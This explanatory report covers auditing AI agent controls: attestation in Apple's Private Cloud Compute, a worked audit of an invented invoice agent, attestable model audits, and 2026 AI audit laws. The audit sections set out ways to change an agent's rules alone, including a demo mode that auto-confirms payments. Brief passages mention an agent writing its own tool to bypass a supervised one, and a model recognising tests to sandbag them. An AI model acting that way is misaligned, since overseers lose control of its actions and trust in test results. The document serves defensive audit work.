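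Trail of Bits' worry about processors came from its own research on LeftoverLocals, a flaw it had disclosed earlier in 2024. The flaw let an attacker read the output of another user's model when both shared a graphics processor. Apple's M2 chip was still vulnerable when the review appeared, while Nvidia's processors had never been vulnerable. Trail of Bits thought PCC's way of distributing requests might help, because an attacker couldn't easily arrange to share a server with a chosen victim.

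The review also says that because Apple collects so little data, its engineers might not notice when users' requests no longer resemble the model's training data and the model's answers get worse.

### The extension to Google Cloud

PCC ran only in Apple's data centres until June 2026, when Apple announced that it would also run in Google's (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). The new servers handle the most demanding work, including agents that use tools. They combine Intel processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip.

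Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two protections for hardware that Apple neither makes nor houses. One is an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC, so an unlisted machine should be detectable. The ledger can't show whether somebody has tampered with a listed machine.

The second protection requires attestations backed by at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak users' data if compromised. An attacker then has to defeat both vendors' technology, whereas one flaw can be enough to forge an attestation backed by a single vendor, as happened with AMD's technology in April 2026. This is especially useful here because Google runs the data centres and also designs one of the chips. Apple doesn't say which vendors back the attestations for which component.

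More vendors also mean more products that could fail. Husain and Nguyen (2026) point out in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that users now have to trust more firmware, attestation systems and supply chains. A second signature makes an attestation harder to forge, but it doesn't prevent a flaw in one processor from leaking that processor's data.

Outsiders may be able to inspect some of the new system more easily than Apple's own servers. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines. Apple also promises to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode. Apple said in June that it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the first users didn't have all of them.

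Apple alone still approves the software, and Google has no say in which versions it approves. If Google installs its own version, Apple's devices won't accept it.

### Whether the log covers models and prompts

Apple built PCC to protect the privacy of requests, and none of its published requirements is that an assistant keep behaving in the same way. Apple promises to log the measurements of all code, but it doesn't promise to log model hashes or system prompts. It says that models have the same integrity protection as code, which guards against tampering. The device sends a prompt and the name of the desired model with each request, so some instructions may be part of the device's software.

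Users therefore can't assume that a new model or a rewritten prompt would show up in the log. The research environment doesn't settle this, because Apple supplies it with demonstration models. Dittmar and colleagues questioned the live model from December 2025 to early March 2026 and concluded from its answers that it had stayed the same, but they had no measurement to confirm this.

Settings raise a similar problem. The *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, dates a large expansion of Apple's Security Guide to July. It reproduces the new table of contents, which includes a chapter on settings and downloaded assets that manage a server's behaviour while it runs. Other chapters cover agents that use tools and keep a limited amount of information between requests.

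Two findings show why settings matter. Dittmar and colleagues found that the live servers ignored the signature on one type of token, although the published source code contains a check for it. Someone who read only the code would probably have assumed the check was on. A flaw that Apple has since fixed showed that checks on approved software can miss changes to its configuration, according to The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Could Let Attackers Write Files as Root* (2026).

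If the invoice agent ran on a system like this, its approval limit might be one of these settings. Somebody could then raise the limit without changing the code's measurement, just as they could with a limit kept in a database.

### When the published version is worse

Even complete measurements wouldn't prevent Apple from publishing a release that treats users badly. Husain and Nguyen tested this on their own computers with two programs that process photographs. Both were in a simulated log, passed the same attestation checks, and returned identical pictures for all 27 photographs. But one secretly kept a gradient, the set of numbers that training uses to adjust a model. From that gradient, the researchers could almost perfectly reconstruct the small version of the photograph that the program had learned from.

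The experiment did not involve Apple's servers and is not evidence that Apple keeps such data. The two programs had different measurements, so a researcher who examined the second one could have found the hidden step. The log guarantees that researchers have something to examine, but someone still has to examine it and understand what they find.

Users can do little once a harmful release is in the log. Their devices accept any listed release, and unlike CCF, PCC has no members who can veto it. Dittmar and colleagues found no setting that restricts Apple's AI features to models on the device, and the device doesn't notify users when it contacts PCC. Someone who objects to a release may have to stop using the features that depend on PCC.

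A stricter device could accept only releases approved by a reviewer the user trusts. Mortensen's example client does this by requiring a release to be both in the log and on a local list of reviewed software. For PCC, Apple would have to publish each image before putting it into service, and an urgent security fix would have to wait for the reviewer's approval.

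## How an auditor tests the controls: a worked audit

Apple gives outsiders software to inspect, but most agent platforms don't, so their customers rely on an auditor with internal access. The audit in this section is invented. The bookkeeping company changed its invoice agent's policy 400 times last year, mostly to add suppliers. Under its procedure, an engineer proposes each change, the finance manager or her deputy approves the exact file, and a deployment program installs it. The policy engine runs in a TEE and signs a record of every payment it allows, including the hash of the policy it applied. The clients want to know whether any one person could have changed the policy alone during the year, and whether anyone did. The company hires an audit firm to answer both questions.

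### Three methods and two kinds of report

NIST's guide to assessing the controls in its SP 800-53 catalogue is called SP 800-53A. NIST (2022) published the current revision in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. Ross and Pillitteri (2024), in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, derive their procedures from that guide and define its three methods:

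- To examine is to review or analyse documents, settings, records and activities. The auditor reads the list of people who may approve a policy.
- To interview is to discuss them with the people involved. The auditor asks the finance manager how she checks a file before she approves it.
- To test is to operate a mechanism or carry out an activity under specified conditions and compare the result with the expected one. The auditor tries to install a file that nobody has approved.

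Each check ends in a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" may mean that the auditor found a fault, but Ross and Pillitteri also allow it when the auditor couldn't get enough information to decide. For example, if the company has lost its logs for March, the auditor can't record "satisfied" for that month just because nothing looks wrong.

The clients also need to know which dates the audit covers. Service companies often give their customers a SOC 2 report, which contains an independent accountant's opinion on their controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively throughout a period, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. The period is usually six to twelve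 months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022).

Suppose the company had introduced its second approver on 30 November. It could have received a clean Type 1 report dated 1 December, even though engineers had been changing the policy without a second approval for 11 months. A Type 2 report for the whole year would have had to cover those months, so the clients ask for Type 2.

Even a Type 2 report can leave out what the clients care about. The accountant judges the controls against the company's own service commitments and system requirements, so a company that has promised its clients nothing about the approval limit may get a clean report that doesn't mention the limit. The company may also choose the "carve-out method", which excludes the controls of a supplier, such as a cloud provider, from the examination. If the policy engine were a cloud service like AgentCore, part of the most important control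 could fall outside the report.

### Finding every place where rules live

The company gives the auditor a list of the agent's rules, consisting of the system prompt, the policy file and the guardrail's settings. To check the list, she starts a copy of the agent on a test machine, sends it an invoice, and records every file it opens, every database it queries and every network address it contacts. Then she asks who can change each of these.

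Her own list also includes the model version and the tool permissions, which the company had forgotten, and a switch called "demo mode". When the policy engine requires a client's confirmation, a separate program sends the request to the client's employee and reports the reply. In demo mode, that program confirms every request itself, so that the sales staff can show the agent to prospective clients. Anyone who turns on demo mode for a real client removes the 1,000-dollar limit without changing the policy file or its hash.

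She also notes which program enforces each rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that a guardrail in the agent's own code cannot be audited, updated or enforced independently of the agent. The bookkeeping company's guardrail is built this way. She can still test how it behaves today, but she has to treat every release of the agent as a possible change to the guardrail.

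### Finding accounts that combine powers

Next, the auditor lists who can edit, approve or deploy a rule, and who can alter the logs. She takes the permissions from the systems, because an organisation chart shows only what access people are supposed to have.

| Account | Edit | Approve | Deploy | Alter logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | No | No | No |
| Finance manager and deputy | No | Yes | No | No |
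| Deployment program | No | No | Yes | No |
| Help desk | No | By resetting the finance manager's login | No | No |
| Cloud administrator | Yes | By adding an approver | By reading the deployment program's key | Yes |
| Emergency account | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The first three rows match the company's procedure. Help desk staff can reset the finance manager's password and register a new phone for her login codes, so one of them could approve a change in her name, even though the help desk looks harmless in the permission settings. To find such routes, the auditor has to check who could give themselves each power or use it by logging in as someone else.

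The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces NIST's warning that violations of separation of duties can span systems. An engineer might have only editing rights in the code repository and only deployment rights in the cloud, so an access review of either system alone would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore combines the lists and groups the accounts by person, using the payroll because the platform's administrators don't maintain the payroll. She finds an engineer who used to work in finance and still has his old approver's account.

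Contractors need the same check. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing software supply chain risks, gives the example of denying contracted developers the right to promote their own code to production.

The company can close the old approver's account in a minute and require a manager's consent for resets of approvers' logins, but it can't easily do without a cloud administrator. The auditor therefore asks whether the logs are also copied somewhere the administrator can't reach. The company only began copying them there in May, so for January to April she has no evidence about changes whose records the administrator could have erased.

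### Following one change

The auditor then follows a single change from the request to its first effect. She picks number 217, which added a supplier's new bank account, and collects these records:

1. The supplier's request to change its account, and the engineer's proposal.
2. The finance manager's approval, with its time and the hash of the file she approved.
3. The deployment program's record of the file it installed.
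4. The policy engine's record of the first payment under the new policy.
5. The bank's record of that payment.

The auditor checks that the hashes in the second, third and fourth records match and that the approval came before the deployment. Both checks pass. But the finance manager approved the 600-line file 11 seconds after the engineer proposed it.

The auditor interviews her. She says that she trusts the engineer and checks only that the ticket mentions a supplier she knows. An auditor who read only the records would have passed this approval. Kaptein and colleagues similarly warn that a person who approves an agent's actions may be no more than a "rubber stamp" when there is a lot of text to read and little time. The auditor measures the delay for all 400 changes and finds that 140 approvals took less than 30 seconds. A short delay doesn't prove that nobody read the file, because the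 two people may have discussed it beforehand, but with 140 such approvals the auditor can't report that two people checked each change.

Tracing one change shows that the procedure exists and that somebody has followed it at least once. That provides much of the evidence needed for a Type 1 opinion, but little evidence that the other 399 changes followed the procedure.

### Trying to change a rule alone

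The auditor has written permission to attack the control. She agrees beforehand which systems she may touch, when she has to stop and how she will undo her changes. The staff who watch the alarms don't know about the test, because she also wants to find out whether they notice it. In a penetration test, an assessor simulates an attacker. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*, a set of online notes on NIST's guide, lists similar terms for such a test: the environment, the kind of attacker, the objective, the effort and the rules of engagement.

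The auditor works from an ordinary engineer's account, except where the table lists a different one. She uses a test client whose bank account holds 20 dollars, so a successful attack can do little harm.

| Attempt | Result | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a change and approve it from the same account | Refused | Nobody had to |
| Approve it from the former finance employee's second account | Succeeded | Nobody |
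| Replace the file after the approval | Refused, because the hash differed | Security team, the same day |
| Reuse an approval from the previous year | Refused | Nobody |
| As cloud administrator, write a new policy file directly to the server | Succeeded at the next restart | A client's verifier, within an hour |
| Turn on demo mode | Succeeded | Nobody for two days, when the auditor turned it off |

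The refusals should leave records as well. Under an enhancement of NIST's control CM-5, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, the system automatically generates audit records when it enforces restrictions on changes. The auditor finds all three of her refused attempts in the log. If one had been missing, she would have had reason to doubt the log's other entries.

Three of the six attempts succeeded, and one would have been enough to disprove the claim that nobody can change a rule alone. If all six had failed, she could have reported only that those six failed. The notes on NIST's guide suggest treating a penetration test more as a way to find weaknesses and estimate how much effort an attacker would need than as a way to verify security features.

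### Emergency access

The company has an emergency account for nights when nobody can reach an approver. Its password is in a digital safe, which alerts the security manager whenever somebody opens it. The auditor compares the safe's record with the company's outage reports. Engineers opened the safe 14 times in the year. Twelve of the openings match an outage and a review on the next working day, but the other two match neither.

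She questions the engineer who opened the safe both times. He says that he needed to change a setting on a Friday afternoon and that the finance manager had already gone home. This may be true, and the setting may have been trivial, but the company's procedure forbids this kind of use.

Someone who has read the password once can use it again without opening the safe, so the auditor also checks that the company changed the password after every use. It did so 13 times. After the use in August it waited nine days, so she also has to check every login to the emergency account during that period. Finally, she opens the safe herself one evening to see who calls, and the security manager phones after 20 minutes.

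### What a sample of 25 can miss

An auditor usually judges the whole year from a sample. According to *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report*, by the audit firm Wolf & Company, a Type 2 report adds random sampling across the period. Suppose the auditor picks 25 of the 400 changes at random and checks the approval of each.

If 20 of the 400 had no approval, the chance that her sample contains none of the 20 is the number of ways to choose 25 changes from the 380 good ones, divided by the number of ways to choose 25 from all 400:

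$$P(\text{miss all}) = \frac{\binom{380}{25}}{\binom{400}{25}} \approx 0.27$$

If a company skips the approval rule on one change in 20, a random sample of 25 from 400 changes still has a better than one-in-four chance of containing no violations. If only one change lacked approval, the sample would have a 6.25% chance of including it.

| Changes without approval | Chance that a sample of 25 finds at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
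|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.25% | 380 |
| 5 | 28% | 180 |
| 20 | 73% | 55 |

By the same arithmetic, if 43 of the 400 changes were unapproved, a sample of 25 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, a clean sample therefore can't rule out that more than a tenth of the changes had no approval.

Sampling is better at finding common, similar errors, such as a deputy forgetting to sign when the manager is on holiday, than at finding the one change a dishonest engineer needs. An auditor can improve her chances of finding that change by sorting the changes first. Suppose 30 of the 400 changes affect the approval limit, the tool permissions or the logging settings. She checks all 30 and takes her sample from the rest. For the most thorough examinations, the notes on NIST's guide recommend a similar approach, combining a large sample with specific items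 that the assessor considers particularly important.

### Comparing every deployed hash

The auditor can check every hash rather than a sample, because a computer can compare hashes much faster than a person can read tickets. The company's approved list has 401 hashes, one for the policy in force on 1 January and one for each of the 400 changes. The policy engine's signed records cover 60,000 payments and contain 403 different hashes, two of which aren't on the approved list.

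An engineer used the emergency account to install the first policy during an outage in June. Two people reviewed it the next day, but nobody added it to the list. The second policy was in force from a Friday evening in November until that Sunday night. A backup still contains the file, which sets the approval limit at 10,000 dollars. That weekend the agent paid 17 invoices, including one for 9,400 dollars that nobody confirmed.

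The November change has no ticket, proposal or approval. If the auditor had checked all 400 tickets, she would have found nothing wrong with them and still missed it. A sample of any size can include only changes on the list it is drawn from, so it misses changes made outside the process. Changes can also be missing from the list by accident, because busy platforms can lose log entries.

Auditors therefore check whether each approved change on the list was deployed and whether each change deployed on the systems is on the list. Only the second check can reveal a change that somebody kept off the list. The auditor also has to start from records that the suspect can't edit. The signed payment records are a good choice because the cloud administrator can delete them but can't forge them. To find deletions, she compares them with the bank's statement, which the company doesn't control.

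Here the bank lists 60,003 payments, three more than the policy engine recorded. The bank confirms that an employee made all three through its website, with her own login, while the agent was down. If she had not made them, the missing records would have meant that somebody had deleted records or that the agent could bypass the engine.

The auditor also has to compare dates. If somebody reinstalls a March policy in October, its hash is still on the approved list even though a stricter version has replaced it. The auditor therefore adds one column to the same table to check that each payment's hash belongs to the version that should have been in force at that moment.

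Without a record for each payment, she would have to rely on readings taken at intervals. If a verifier requests an attestation once an hour, a change that lasts 20 minutes has only a one-in-three chance of being caught. Someone who knows the schedule can avoid every reading, so the verifier should request them at random times.

None of this works if the auditor accepts evidence that the company has prepared for her. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* describes a whistleblower's allegations that Delve, a start-up that helps companies pass audits, fabricated evidence of controls and generated fraudulent reports for hundreds of customers. Delve disputes parts of the claims. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC reports, says in *System and Organization Controls* that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it doesn't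 name. Whatever the outcome, a client who receives a SOC 2 report should ask where the auditor got the evidence. A screenshot of the approval settings is much weaker evidence than records the auditor exported herself.

### Verifying an attestation

The hash comparison relies on the policy engine's signature, so the auditor must verify that the engine is genuine. She requests an attestation from the TEE and checks it in seven steps, each of which guards against a different attack.

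1. **Fresh challenge.** She sends the TEE a random number and checks that the signed statement contains it, so the company can't pass off an attestation that it saved last month.
2. **Signature.** She follows the chain of certificates from the signature to the hardware vendor's root certificate, which she has downloaded from the vendor. If she used a root certificate from the company, the company could have signed everything itself.
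3. **Hardware status.** She checks that the vendor hasn't revoked the certificate, that the firmware is recent enough to include the known fixes, and that debugging is off, since a debugging mode can let the host read the TEE's memory.
4. **Measurement.** She rebuilds the policy engine from its source code on her own computer and compares the resulting measurement with the attested one. Someone on her team also reads the code, because a match would be just as good for an engine with a back door in its published source.
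5. **Policy hash.** She hashes the policy that the clients have agreed to, with the limit at 1,000 dollars, and compares it with the attested hash. She takes that file from a client, as the company's copy might be the one with 10,000 in it.
6. **Log entry.** If the company publishes its policies in a transparency log, she checks the proof that this version is in it. She then compares the log's signed root with one that a client saved, to rule out a second log made for her.
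7. **Path of the payments.** She looks for evidence that every payment passes through the attested engine.

The last step is the hardest, because an attestation describes one program and can't show that no other program exists. The auditor asks the bank, not the company, for a list of all credentials that can make payments from the clients' accounts. She finds two, one inside the TEE and one belonging to the employee who paid the three invoices by hand. She also checks that the bank's interface rejects payments the agent's machine attempts without the engine's credential. The matched bank statement is further evidence for the past year.

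Agents that can write and run code make this harder. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes its own function to send emails, bypassing the company's supervised email tool. If the invoice agent could obtain a bank credential, it could do the same with payments. Keeping the only automatic credential inside the TEE protects against this better than any instruction in the prompt.

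The seven steps describe the engine only at the moment of the auditor's challenge. For a Type 2 opinion, she also needs the year's signed records. She checks that each record was signed with a key that the TEE held under the same measurement, or under the measurement of an earlier version that she has also rebuilt. The company updated the engine three times in the year, so she has to rebuild four versions.

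### Tying test results to the deployed model

An auditor may also want to test how well the model resists forged invoices. But the company could have her test a careful model and then run a cheaper one, and she can't reliably detect such a swap by questioning the service from outside. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to tie a test result to the exact model that users later reach. The method also lets the model's provider keep the weights (the numbers that make up the model) secret from the auditor, and lets her keep her questions secret from the provider, which could otherwise train the model to answer them.

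The method has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. If the model is too large for the TEE that will run the audit, another TEE makes a smaller, quantised copy and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two.
2. **Audit.** A new TEE starts from a public software image, generates an encryption key and attests to both. The provider and the auditor each check this attestation. The provider then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area from which neither side's code can tamper with the measurements, and releases a single overall score.
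3. **Use.** Another TEE fetches the audit's attestation from a transparency log and loads the model. If the model's hash differs from the audited one, it stops. With each answer, the user receives an attestation that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the score.

The audit's attestation can be written as

$$A_{M_q,\,AC,\,AD \,\to\, R},$$

where $M_q$ is the quantised model, $AC$ the audit code, $AD$ the audit data and $R$ the score. The statement contains hashes of the first three, so nobody can later attach the score to another model or to an easier test.

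Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions), a summarisation test, and ToxicChat (a check for toxic answers). To save memory in the enclave, they quantised the model to four bits per number. For comparison, they ran the same quantised model outside the enclave and a more precise 16-bit version on a GPU.

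| Measure | Enclave, 4 processor cores | 4 cores without enclave | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference texts (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 2.2 times that of an ordinary processor and 21.7 times that of a graphics processor. But the 21.7 figure compares the cores outside the enclave with the graphics processor. By the prices in the table, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the graphics processor.

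A single audit with a test of 100,000 tokens would still take only about 15 hours in the enclave and cost less than six dollars. The main obstacle is the third stage, because every answer to a user must also come from a TEE. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect a GPU with its own TEE, such as the H100 that Omega uses, to reduce the overhead to about five times.

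Judging by these scores, the enclave doesn't noticeably distort a test. With 500 questions, chance alone can shift an MMLU score by about four percentage points either way, so the difference between 51.4% and 52.6% could be chance. The gap to 58.9% is larger, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to the quantised model's lower precision and to a difference in how much text the model could take in at once.

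That gap matters for the preparation stage, which lets a provider audit the small model and deploy the large one. The attestation proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that they behave alike. In this case the deployed model would probably do better than the audit score. On other tests it could do worse, so clients should check which of the two hashes the score belongs to.

The published design attests the model, the test and the result, but the invoice agent's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, tools and policy. A model that spots 95% of forged invoices on its own might spot far fewer after somebody tells it to trust a particular supplier. The company would also have to include the prompt and tool list in the audited package, so every correction to the prompt would require a new audit. Jin and colleagues see an advantage here for their own system, which lets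 a developer adopt a guardrail that others have already tested without rerunning a full audit.

A few gaps would remain even then. Keeping the test secret stops the provider from preparing for it, but also stops clients from judging its quality, so they have to trust the auditor and the regulator who agreed on it. A model may recognise that it is being tested and deliberately do badly or well. The published protocols omit protection against replayed messages, which a real system would need. Everyone also has to trust AWS, as with Proof-of-Guardrail. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several vendors' hardware, so that each client can choose which attestation to believe, but then breaking any one vendor's TEE would be enough to leak the model and the questions.

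### What the auditor can report

The auditor finds the company's control "other than satisfied" for the year, because three of her attempts to change a rule by herself succeeded and somebody raised the limit for a weekend in November. She knows from the table of accounts that the cloud administrator could have raised the limit with the deployment program's key, but she doesn't know whether he did. She has only the past 30 days of history for demo mode, because the switch's software keeps no more than that. She asks the clients' employees about a sample of the larger payments, and they remember confirming most of them.

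| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a rule takes two people | Table of accounts; six attempts to make a change alone, of which three succeeded | After repairs, whether a route exists that the auditor didn't try; whether two people would collude |
| Two people approved every policy that was in force | Hashes from 60,000 payments, compared with the approved list; all but two match | Whether the approvers read the files; changes to rules outside the policy file |
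| Engineers used emergency access only in emergencies | 14 openings of the safe, of which 12 match an outage and a review | What the engineers did in the other two cases; uses of a copied password that left no login record |
| Nobody altered the logs | Copies outside the administrator's reach since May | January to April; events that the software never logged |
| The policy engine is genuine and has loaded the agreed policy | Attestation with a fresh challenge, a rebuilt measurement and the clients' policy hash | Undiscovered flaws in the hardware; whether the policy is a good one; any moment without a signed record |
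| Every payment passes through the engine | The bank's list of credentials; the bank statement, matched with the engine's records | Accounts or credentials that the bank left off its list; payments after the audit |
| Clients confirmed every payment above 1,000 dollars | The confirmation program's records; the employees' recollections | Whether somebody turned on demo mode earlier in the year |
| The deployed model is the one that passed the safety test | An attestable audit, if the company adopts one | How the model behaves on other inputs, or with a different prompt and other tools |

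## What laws, standards and company commitments ask auditors to check

The bookkeeping company hired its auditor because its clients asked for an audit, and she could choose which controls to attack. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028. California has begun to regulate auditors, and six companies have promised at the White House to work with outside auditors. These laws and commitments differ in whom they cover, what the auditor measures the company against and what the auditor may see. None expressly requires a second person to approve a change to an AI system's rules.

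### Illinois: annual audits of the largest developers

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

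Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The bookkeeping company trains no models, so the act doesn't cover its invoice agent.

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company manages catastrophic risks, which the act defines as certain risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must cover ten topics, including internal governance, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The act sets no minimum standard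 for most of these topics, so the auditor mostly checks whether the company follows its own framework.

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. She might therefore have to compare hashes on a machine the developer supplies, which she would also need to check. The act doesn't say whether she may try to change a safeguard herself.

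The auditor's report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls. This requirement is the most likely to cover separation of duties, though the audit provisions mention neither separation of duties nor attestation. An auditor could reasonably ask who can switch off a safeguard on their own, but a report that left this question out could still be valid.

Suppose that on Friday an engineer at a large developer switches off a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, then restores it on Monday. If nobody was harmed, the developer would probably not have to report this as a critical safety incident. Even an unauthorised change to a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive the developer to subvert its controls. The auditor might find the change months later if the developer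 had committed to the filter in its framework and kept the logs. A colleague could also tell the state's Attorney General that the company had broken its framework, and the act protects employees responsible for handling such risks from retaliation.

Under the act, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, so a change could be in force for most of a month before the public learns of it. Developers must also publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a substantially modified model. Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides which modifications count as substantial. A new system prompt might never qualify, and the 2025 changes to Grok's prompt would probably have fallen outside the audit because they had little to do with catastrophic risk.

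A developer that skips the audit or breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, and users cannot sue under the act.

### California: rules for the auditors

California's two laws of September 2026 mostly concern who may carry out an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for auditors who satisfy the state's Government Operations Agency that they can assess AI risks. The law doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of the bill's author, Senator McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

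The law gives companies one incentive to be audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court could therefore consider a clean audit, but nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give one.

AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars unregistered people from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from 2029, according to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. If the bookkeeping company's clients want an audit only because their contract sets a 1,000-dollar limit, the audit probably isn't covered, but it would be if a California law required such a limit.

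Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 gives auditors a list of technical controls to test. Under SB 813, the agency judges an auditor's expertise, methods and independence, but the bill has no rule about who may change an AI system's prompt or policy. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a report under AB 1405 must describe the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. An auditor could therefore test separation of duties if those standards required it.

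California's SB 1119, signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. An unannounced change to a chatbot's guardrails could matter in those audits too.

Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadline for the IVO criteria forward from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Mondaq's account of the order gives two dates for the opening of the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to submit recommendations on placing IVOs inside frontier AI companies, having them verify the companies' safety frameworks, and creating a government-verified "kill switch" for frontier models.

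### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers at length:

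1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls and receives reports from the teams that run them and from the auditors.

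The accord separates the people who run the controls from those who check them, which is a common form of separation of duties, but it doesn't require different people to propose and approve a change to a control. The four layers also don't mention attestation, the records an auditor may see, or any duty to publish the auditor's findings.

The external auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, although the phrase sounds like the accountant's test of operating effectiveness. If managers deliberately relax a control, the relaxed version still operates as intended. The bookkeeping company's demo mode also worked as its designers intended.

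Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could still agree on a rule about who may change a safeguard. The signatories also say it may make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

### Standards for ordinary companies

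Most companies that run agents fall outside both the Illinois act and the accord. Their auditors usually work from contracts and general standards. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard published in 2023 for managing AI within an organisation. A certifier checks whether the organisation has defined responsibilities and assessed its risks, and whether it reviews and improves its controls.

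ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls for matters such as roles, event logs and the life cycle of an AI system. It has no separate control for separation of duties, although ISO/IEC 27001, the related standard for information security, does. Neither standard requires an attested policy. An organisation can leave out reference controls if it justifies the omission in its statement of applicability. A client of the bookkeeping company who receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should therefore ask for that statement and check whether the certificate covers the invoice agent.

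NIST's SP 800-53 remains more specific, since its catalogue includes both separation of duties and dual authorisation. NIST has also begun work on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies jointly issued guidance called *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Such guidance binds a private company, and gives an auditor something to enforce, only if a law, a regulator or a contract adopts it.

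The simplest way for the bookkeeping company's clients to get a binding rule is to write one into the contract. The contract could require two named people to approve every change to the approval limit, require the policy engine to attest the policy's hash, and allow the auditor to test both. A SOC 2 auditor could then examine these promises along with the company's other commitments.

SB 813 might eventually make it cheaper to use several standards, because it directs the agency to accept earlier audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements. Mondaq gives ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 as examples but warns that somebody would first have to identify the gaps. If the earlier audit never tested who could change the rules, an audit that reused it would have the same gap.

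### What AI laboratories have promised

Some laboratories have security rules that go further than the laws do. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its stricter protections for model weights included two-party authorisation and tighter change management. These maker-checker controls make it harder for one employee to steal the weights, but they don't necessarily cover changes to the guardrails or system prompts that customers rely on.

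The Illinois act could make a promise like this auditable, because it requires a developer's framework to describe how unreleased weights are protected from unauthorised modification or transfer, including by the developer's own staff. If the developer states in the framework that access requires two people, the auditor can compare each entry in the access log with its approvals. But the auditor may conclude that the promise is outside the scope of the audit if it appears only in a blog post or an internal security document.

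In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Unlike an auditor who comes once a year, an embedded evaluator could see the filter in the earlier example being turned off on Friday and ask about it that evening, before anyone could restore it or lose the logs.

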